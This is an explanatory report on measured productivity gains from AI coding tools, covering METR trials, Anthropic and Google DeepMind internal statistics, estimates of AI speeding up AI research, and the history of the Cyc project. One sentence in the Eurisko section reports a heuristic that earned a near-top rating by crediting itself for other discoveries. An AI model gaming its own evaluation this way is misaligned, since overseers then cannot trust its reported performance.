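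One participant maintained a million-line program that imitates much of a web browser, and did nine tasks with AI and ten without. The agent ignored conventions that were plain from neighbouring files, so its work needed constant checking. It also relied on old versions of web standards from its training instead of reading the current ones. One task that the participant expected to take half an hour took over four hours with AI. Yet repetitive work felt more engaging with the agent, because getting it to do everything unaided became a kind of game. This may be why people felt faster when they were actually slower.

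Faster chips alone would not have eliminated the slowdown. Developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI to respond, and removing all of that waiting would have reduced the slowdown from 19% to about 14%. More computing power might have helped indirectly by letting the AI do more work on each answer and make fewer mistakes.

Earlier experiments had found large gains. In a 2023 trial by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server in 56% less time. But as Becker and colleagues point out, this task was unusually easy for AI, which had probably seen many similar programs in training. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites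 gains of 13% to 22% in weekly code submissions at Microsoft but only about 8% at Accenture.

The company trials conflict with METR's less than they appear to from the headline figures. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the 26% gain came mostly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. METR had deliberately studied senior developers of this kind.

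### The second trial

The 2025 result is for tools that programmers soon replaced. By August of that year, when METR began a second trial, more of them were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which could carry out longer jobs with less supervision. The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). METR again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and the table compares them with those of the first trial. The last column shows the amount of work done per hour with AI, relative to working without it.

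| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time, though METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. The figure does not establish a speedup, because both of the new intervals include zero and METR itself thought the data too unreliable to use. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrected claims that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost.

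The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to give it up for about half of their tasks, and an increasing number of developers refused. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help and wanting to use AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. As a result, the trial had too few of the developers who expected the most from AI.

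In surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

Random assignment cannot correct for this, because a withheld task appears in neither group. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four, so it would cut the total from 100 hours to 77, a saving of 23%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI saves half the time, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 62 with it. A perfectly run trial of those seven would find a saving of only 11%.

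Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, this too would have made working without AI look faster than it was.

Recording time had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy, and some ran several agents at once. For example, a developer might hand four tasks that would each take two hours by hand to four agents, and have them all finished after three hours. Logging three hours for each task would make work with AI look 50% slower. Dividing the three hours among the tasks gives 45 minutes each, a saving of more than 60%.

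METR (2026) concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. These conclusions are fair, because the biases METR describes mostly push in one direction, but nobody recorded the missing tasks, so no one can calculate the correction.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, pooled all the released data and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% elsewhere. To gauge the effect of selection, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as the best cases observed. This raised the overall saving to 20%.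 These assumptions favoured a large effect, so the 20% is better read as a test of how much selection might matter than as an estimate.

### Asking people how much faster they are

If programmers won't work without AI, researchers can ask them how much it helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times faster. But speed may overstate the benefit when people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data they could have inspected directly. METR therefore also asked, in three ways, how much more valuable respondents' work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

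The 2025 trial gives reason to distrust such answers, since its developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. The survey's respondents retrospectively put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, though METR had measured a slowdown in its own sample for that period. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also checked the claims of the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the finished work of only two, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

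The true gain in 2026 could still have been above zero. The error in 2025 came from a small group using older tools, so subtracting it from an answer of "three times" would not give a reliable estimate.

### Controlled results from later in 2026

In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids most of the selection problem, because everyone got the same task and nobody had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active human work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

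That is a large difference between two models released within the same year, but it comes from a single task where success was unusually easy to measure, since an agent can time a script, change it and time it again. The pilot also gives no figure comparing work with AI to work without it.

A US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, which made it possible to compare models in ordinary work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had stayed with another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

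The title claims more than this measure can support. The developers were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample, developers had merged 95% of the requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A better model might have produced larger or more useful changes without affecting the merge rate. Hua also found that developers opened about as many requests a day during the suspension as before it, which is somewhat better evidence that losing the model did not slow them down much.

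The longest of these trials randomised people instead of tasks. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave two months of free Claude Code to 400 researchers, picked at random from a group who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over six months, they began 14% more empirical studies than the control group but submitted or posted no more papers, though six months is a short time to produce one. The control group could also use AI, and 35% of them used it for analysis, compared with 42% of those with free access, so the trial probably understates the tools' effect on someone who relies on them.

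### From faster tasks to more software

A trial like METR's can show whether a tool shortens a particular job for a particular kind of programmer, which neither project records nor surveys do well. It leaves out work that nobody would have attempted without AI, which Luu considered the main benefit of better tools. It also covers only part of the process, since METR counted the time developers spent responding to reviewers but not the time reviewers spent reading the code, which a company also has to find.

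Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked more of that process using the records of 718 companies that had adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes came back for revision.

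Those figures roughly match Amdahl's law. If coding takes 30% of the effort, as in the estimate QSM cites, making it 1.3 times faster raises total output by only about 7%. The comparison is rough because more lines of code need not mean faster coding, and companies that adopted agents early may differ from the rest in ways the study could not control for.

Mert Demirer and colleagues found the same tapering on a larger scale. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. So the limit on output had partly moved from writing code to later steps, most visibly review. Company-wide counts of code, like the eightfold rise at Anthropic that Thomas Kwa analyses in METR's *Notes*, include the extra work that a task-level trial misses, but they don't measure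 how much of the new code was worth having.

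## Software output inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The eightfold rise comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic's staff use new Claude models before their public release, so the company's records are some of the best evidence of what happens when programmers hand most of their coding to agents.

### Code merged at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure includes only merged lines that the company could trace to Claude, and some of the remaining lines came from other programs that generate code automatically.

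Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. Kwa puts the rate at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. An eightfold rise is three doublings, which took Anthropic about a year and a half. They would have taken 18 years at the six-year doubling time that Kurzweil remembered.

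The eightfold rise is in an average, though Anthropic attributes it to "the typical engineer". Kwa points out that the company divides all its merged code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. A few people running many agents could therefore raise the figure a lot.

The share of code that AI writes is quoted more often than any of this, but it's a poor measure of speed. A share of 80% means five times as much code if people still write as much by hand as before, but it could mean no increase if AI only writes what people used to type. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and then to 75%. Those numbers alone don't show whether Google now produces more software.

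If Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did before they had AI, and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times their old output. People are unlikely to have typed all of that, especially at a company where one employee had not written any code for about five months. If Claude writes 90%, the remainder is 0.8 times the old output, which is more plausible. The leaders' higher figure is therefore probably closer to Claude's true share.

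In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) considered an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company had framed them.

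Anthropic warns that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would hardly have paid for four years of work on these fixes, so they were probably worth less than that work would have cost.

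### What eight times the code implies for research

In a July 2026 analysis, Thomas Kwa tries to estimate researcher uplift from lines of code. An uplift of three means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast.

The model divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. Let β be the share of working time that coding took before AI, and let *M* be the factor by which code output has risen. In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is

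$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked, and assumes that AI speeds up only coding. Each doubling of code then multiplies research output by √2, or about 1.41, and three doublings multiply it by 2.83.

Code output would have risen much less if the other work were a strict bottleneck. Suppose every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, and a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on each. If coding becomes instant, the researcher can think for all 40 hours and run twice as many experiments, which need only twice as much code. In general, code output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of time originally spent coding. This is Amdahl's law with instant coding. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so Kwa rules out a strict bottleneck.

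Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution σ, which is low when extra code is worth little without more of the other work. For each value, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, assuming researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
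| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will write eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which leaves most of their week for the other work. They spend most of the week coding if extra code is very useful, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. This stability is partly luck, since it is strongest when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4. If code output had risen thirtyfold, the uplift would depend much more on σ.

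The uplift depends a good deal on β, which Kwa kept at one half for simplicity. If coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, the uplift is 2. At 30%, the share of effort that QSM cites for coding and unit testing, it is 1.9, and at the one sixth in Brooks's rule for schedules it is 1.4. AI researchers may well have spent more of their time coding than people building business software did, but a better estimate of β would require records of how researchers spent their time rather than a median of opinions.

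### How much the extra lines are worth

The calculation also assumes that a line of code merged in 2026 is worth as much as one merged earlier. Kwa tests this assumption in several ways. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as throwaway scripts, more than high-stakes code, such as the code that controls a large experiment, so in one test Kwa sets the high-stakes speed-up to the cube root of the low-stakes speed-up. If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two, low-stakes code becomes 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times. The uplift is then 2.5, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 for the other divisions of time that Kwa finds plausible.

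AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were about 1.8 times as long with it (interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, its real output has risen by a factor of 4.4 instead of eight, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about half of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models don't seem much wordier. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out code that is barely worth having, which people may write more of as coding gets easier. Staff at METR have used AI to build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

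Kwa concedes that people may also write code because they enjoy working with agents. This matters most for the argument against a strict bottleneck, since eight times the code rules one out only if people wrote the additional code because it helped their research. If they wrote it because it took almost no effort, much of it could be doing little to advance the research, and the bottleneck could still exist.

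The uplift could also be higher. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing all this, Kwa estimates that the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, and thinks it is probably above 2.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the rise in real code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worried more than Kwa about which people the average covers. The two mainly disagree about how far to discount the extra lines. Anthropic could narrow that disagreement by examining samples of its own code, but outsiders can't.

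AI-written code can work and still be far from acceptable to the project it was written for. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer, the person who looks after its code, would merge them. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic reports that models had gone from a few per cent to nearly the maximum in two years on SWE-bench, an older test in which a change has to fix a real bug and pass the project's own tests.

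The 49.1% figure gives some idea of how much work remains after an agent's attempt. If maintainers would merge about half of the changes, they have to read about two for every one they accept. The figure can't be used to discount Anthropic's merged lines, because somebody has already accepted those, perhaps after several corrections.

### From research output to faster AI progress

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so making them twice as fast does not make AI progress twice as fast. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, if compute stays the same, a laboratory's overall speed-up is the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that its speed-up from AI was "well short of" a doubling.

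By autumn 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data and interviews with its researchers, and METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

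Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its public statement in August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

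Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with so much of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

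Cotra works backwards from the doubling to the researcher uplift it would require. A model's capabilities depend on software and on the compute used to train it, and researchers speed up only the software. For the overall pace of progress to double, software progress must become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Software progress depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra's final guess is an uplift of about 10, compared with the figure of about 12 that Anthropic staff had informally reported.

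That is four times Kwa's estimate from a few months earlier. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but Cotra's method also magnifies any error in its starting point. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times, not 1.9. If software supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress, doubling the overall pace requires software progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. On the same assumption, an acceleration of 1.4 requires software progress to be only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and squaring that gives an uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2, close to Kwa's estimate. METR suggested that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

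### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a new model, states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development, and that AI is automating some of the work but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed that to more compute and organisational investment.

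Google DeepMind had nonetheless automated about as much of its coding as Anthropic. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was completing 91.3% of code changes there by September. If the share of code written by AI were a good guide to the pace of research, research at the two laboratories should have sped up by similar amounts.

The claim that about 88% of changes still needed a human also comes from these statistics. Google DeepMind counted a change as fully autonomous if a person gave the agent fewer than three rounds of instructions, and 11.9% of changes qualified. The other 88.1% include changes whose central parts an engineer rewrote by hand. By this definition, they also include changes where an agent worked for hours and a person sent it three short messages. The figure shows that people are still involved in most changes, but not how much of their time this takes,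 which the uplift depends on.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller account and describes AI systems helping researchers design models, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process ran without people.

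The October finding and the November remark can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without accelerating it. If improvements become 30% harder to find each year and AI makes researchers 30% faster, progress stays on its old trend, but would fall below that trend without AI. A steady index is consistent with both this case and one in which AI made no difference.

Kavukcuoglu was also referring partly to how often the company released models. It launched four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance between speed and depth. More frequent launches don't necessarily mean the best model is improving faster. Some of the gains may also have come too late to appear in the October report, since its code statistics stopped in September.

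The October statement is the better evidence about pace because it rests on a measured trend. The phrase "a major factor" gives no number, and it is a convenient claim for the head of an AI company to make about new products. But Google DeepMind was assessing its own risks in October, and a finding of no acceleration was also convenient for the company. Nobody has published an outside assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic.

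The difference between the two companies is harder to dismiss, since both reported how fast progress was, not just how much AI helped. They used different indexes, which may include different models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are added. Anthropic may also have got more out of its agents.

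### Review, choosing experiments and compute

Typing code no longer limits either company much. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck, which it describes as an example of Amdahl's law. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which makes it a valuable addition to human review.

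Choosing what to work on is the next limit. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Claude works very well once somebody has set a goal and a way to measure success. One of Anthropic's tests, which it repeats with every model, asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that these numbers depend on how inefficient the original program was.

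Agents have also planned whole series of experiments. Anthropic had them work on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

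The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models suggest a next step based on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model from five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

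In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a new training method without help. They compared the agents' attempts with a technique that lets an AI system learn from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. The test used only one successful human idea for comparison, and most researchers would probably not have matched it either. Still, the result suggests that finding a good idea remains much harder for agents than carrying one out.

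Experiments are also limited by the availability of compute. Anthropic says that carrying out research now takes almost no human time but still requires compute, and a large training run takes months however quickly someone writes its code. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but the company redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

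Faster hardware would help directly with this last step. It did little for programmers between 2021 and 2024, when chips kept improving but the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged stayed the same. Their output rose only after the company had used its computers to train models that could do the coding.

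## Cyc: entering common sense by hand

People have had to write down knowledge for AI systems as well as write their code. Cyc, whose approach Kurzweil rejected, is the largest attempt to enter that knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist from Stanford, started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and led it until he died in 2023. He wanted to give a computer common sense by entering it one statement at a time.

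### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

Lenat had designed his earlier programs to make discoveries on their own. AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. One heuristic was to look for a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM altered and combined its concepts until it arrived at the natural numbers, the primes, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped finding anything interesting and went back to simple arithmetic. The automated super-mathematicians that AM seemed to make possible never appeared, as Haase noted in *Discovery Systems* (1987).

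In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat argued that AM had stopped making discoveries because it couldn't invent new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. His next program, Eurisko, could invent them, and in 1981 and 1982 it designed fleets that won a tournament in a space-battle game. But it had a lot of help from Lenat, who, according to the journalist George Johnson, left it running overnight, then encouraged its most promising conjectures in the morning and weeded out the mistakes. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. One of Eurisko's heuristics had earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself among the discoverers of other good ideas. Eurisko eventually stopped making discoveries too.

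Lenat drew two conclusions from this. The first was about how programs represent ideas. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language so close to mathematics that a small change to one concept usually produced another meaningful one. Similar changes to a heuristic usually produced nonsense, as Lenat and Brown explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). The second conclusion, which led to Cyc, was that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat thought people keep having new ideas because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge.

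In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two major limits on building large software: its brittleness when something unforeseen happens, and the labour it takes. Lanier made much the same complaint 15 years later. Lenat and colleagues thought that machine learning and programs that understood English, which looked like ways around both limits, would not scale up without a large base of knowledge about the world.

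A program needs some common sense before it can pick up more by reading. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A program without knowledge of police and demonstrators can't work out which group is meant. Lenat (1995), in a second article titled *CYC*, recalled that he saw no alternative to writing the first million statements by hand.

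### What an entry looks like

Cyc's knowledge base, its store of facts and rules in a formal language, contains things that nobody would bother to tell another person. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "People love their children", which looks like this in logic:

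$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{is-a}(x,\text{Person}) \land \text{parent}(x,y)\big) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y).$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". For every *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*.

A program can combine such rules without understanding English. Suppose Cyc is asked whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It would need five more rules, among them that a daughter is a child, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. These steps also explain the answer, and a user can inspect each one.

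Cyc treats nearly all its rules as true by default and lets more specific ones override them, because even a rule like "parents love their children" has exceptions. It also assigns each rule to a context, because some rules hold only in certain situations. For example, you can't normally see a person's heart, but a surgeon can during an operation. At first Cyc's staff gave every rule a numerical probability. They stopped because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and tiny differences between those numbers could decide an answer.

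Finding the rules took more thought than typing them. Cyc's staff read ordinary text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If someone is described as leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know the head is the horse's, but if "its roof" was wet, they know the roof is the barn's. They can tell because horses have heads, and barns have roofs but no heads. Staff then looked for the most general version of each fact that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and added that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with other horses. It was possible to generalise too far. For example, two objects don't normally share a part, but they can share an owner or a price.

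### Five entries an hour

Lenat reported that by 1995 Cyc's staff had spent about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million assertions (rules and facts). Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc* (2025), gives later totals of 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The rates below come from dividing these figures, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

| | By 1995 | Later totals |
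|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 1 million | 30 million |
| Person-years | 100 | 2,000 |
| Assertions per person-year | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Assertions per working hour | 5 | 7.5 |

An assertion took 12 minutes on the earlier figures and eight on the later ones. The knowledge base grew thirtyfold because labour increased twentyfold and the work became 1.5 times faster. Even that speedup may be partly due to easier material. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded in the 1990s to continue the project, did more and more commercial work, and turning a firm's written rules into logic is easier than working out what everybody knows.

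The later totals work out to about $7 per assertion and $100,000 per person-year. Cycorp says $100 million went into Cyc in its first decade, which would be $1 million for each of Lenat's 100 person-years. Either much of the money paid for other things or one of the figures is wrong, so the labour figures are safer to use than the cost figures.

Counting assertions, like counting lines of code, can make a team look less productive when it gets better at generalising. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a "red herring" because one good rule can replace a huge number of poor ones. For example, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. It had one rule that any two of them are more or less unrelated unless one is a kind of the other, plus about a thousand statements like "Surgeons are doctors". Without the rule, it would have needed up to a million more statements like "Surgeons are rarely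 masons".

Faster computers would hardly have changed the rate of entry, because in 2023 people were still writing the assertions and checking each one by hand. They had software that suggested generalisations and flagged contradictions with existing entries. Lenat and Marcus say that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer. Brooks's law is narrower, since it covers only projects that are already late.

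Computing power did limit how Cyc used its knowledge. Cyc's language can express what one government believes another wants, but reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Cyc had a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle draw any conclusion by searching through combinations of rules. The staff noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They turned it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

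Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, up from 20 in 1989. One program looks up whether a place lies inside another, and a second balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its staff would ask human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, then write another specialised program. The shortage of computing power therefore created more manual work. A faster machine might have saved some of that work, though Lenat doubted that a fast general method existed.

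### How fast people learn

Human learning offers a comparison, though the published estimates measure different things. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Thomas Landauer (1986) measured long-term memory in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. In one kind of experiment, people guessed words missing from a text, and Landauer calculated in bits how much better they guessed if they had read it before. He estimated that people retained roughly two bits a second while studying and that an adult had accumulated around a billion bits.

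In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people take in information and act on it, whether or not they remember it afterwards. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because a reader can guess much of English from context. The typist therefore handles about ten bits a second. They found similar rates for activities as different as playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded.

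"You have to be awake to eat" is about 30 characters long, or 30 bits by the same rule. At five assertions an hour, a member of Cyc's staff entered about 150 bits an hour, or 0.04 bits a second. That is about 50 times slower than Landauer's rate and 240 times slower than Zheng and Meister's. The conversion is crude, and an assertion could contain more than 30 bits. Cyc had about 100,000 concepts by 1995, and picking one of them takes 17 bits, so an assertion that uses four concepts could contain nearly 70 bits. Entry would still be about 20 times slower than Landauer's rate for human memory.

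Typing the sentence would have taken three seconds. The rest of the 12 minutes went on finding something worth saying, deciding how general to make it and fitting it in with what had already been entered, which is the kind of work Brooks called essential. A child can learn the same fact without doing any of this consciously.

### The plan to learn by reading

In 1993 Lenat and Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc for years, wrote that the project's central assumption was that content was the bottleneck in AI. They argued that researchers could get only so far by adjusting an empty program, and that sooner or later someone had to "bite the Content bullet". But Lenat meant people to enter only enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to start reading for itself. The more it read, the better it would understand the next text, and eventually it would run its own experiments.

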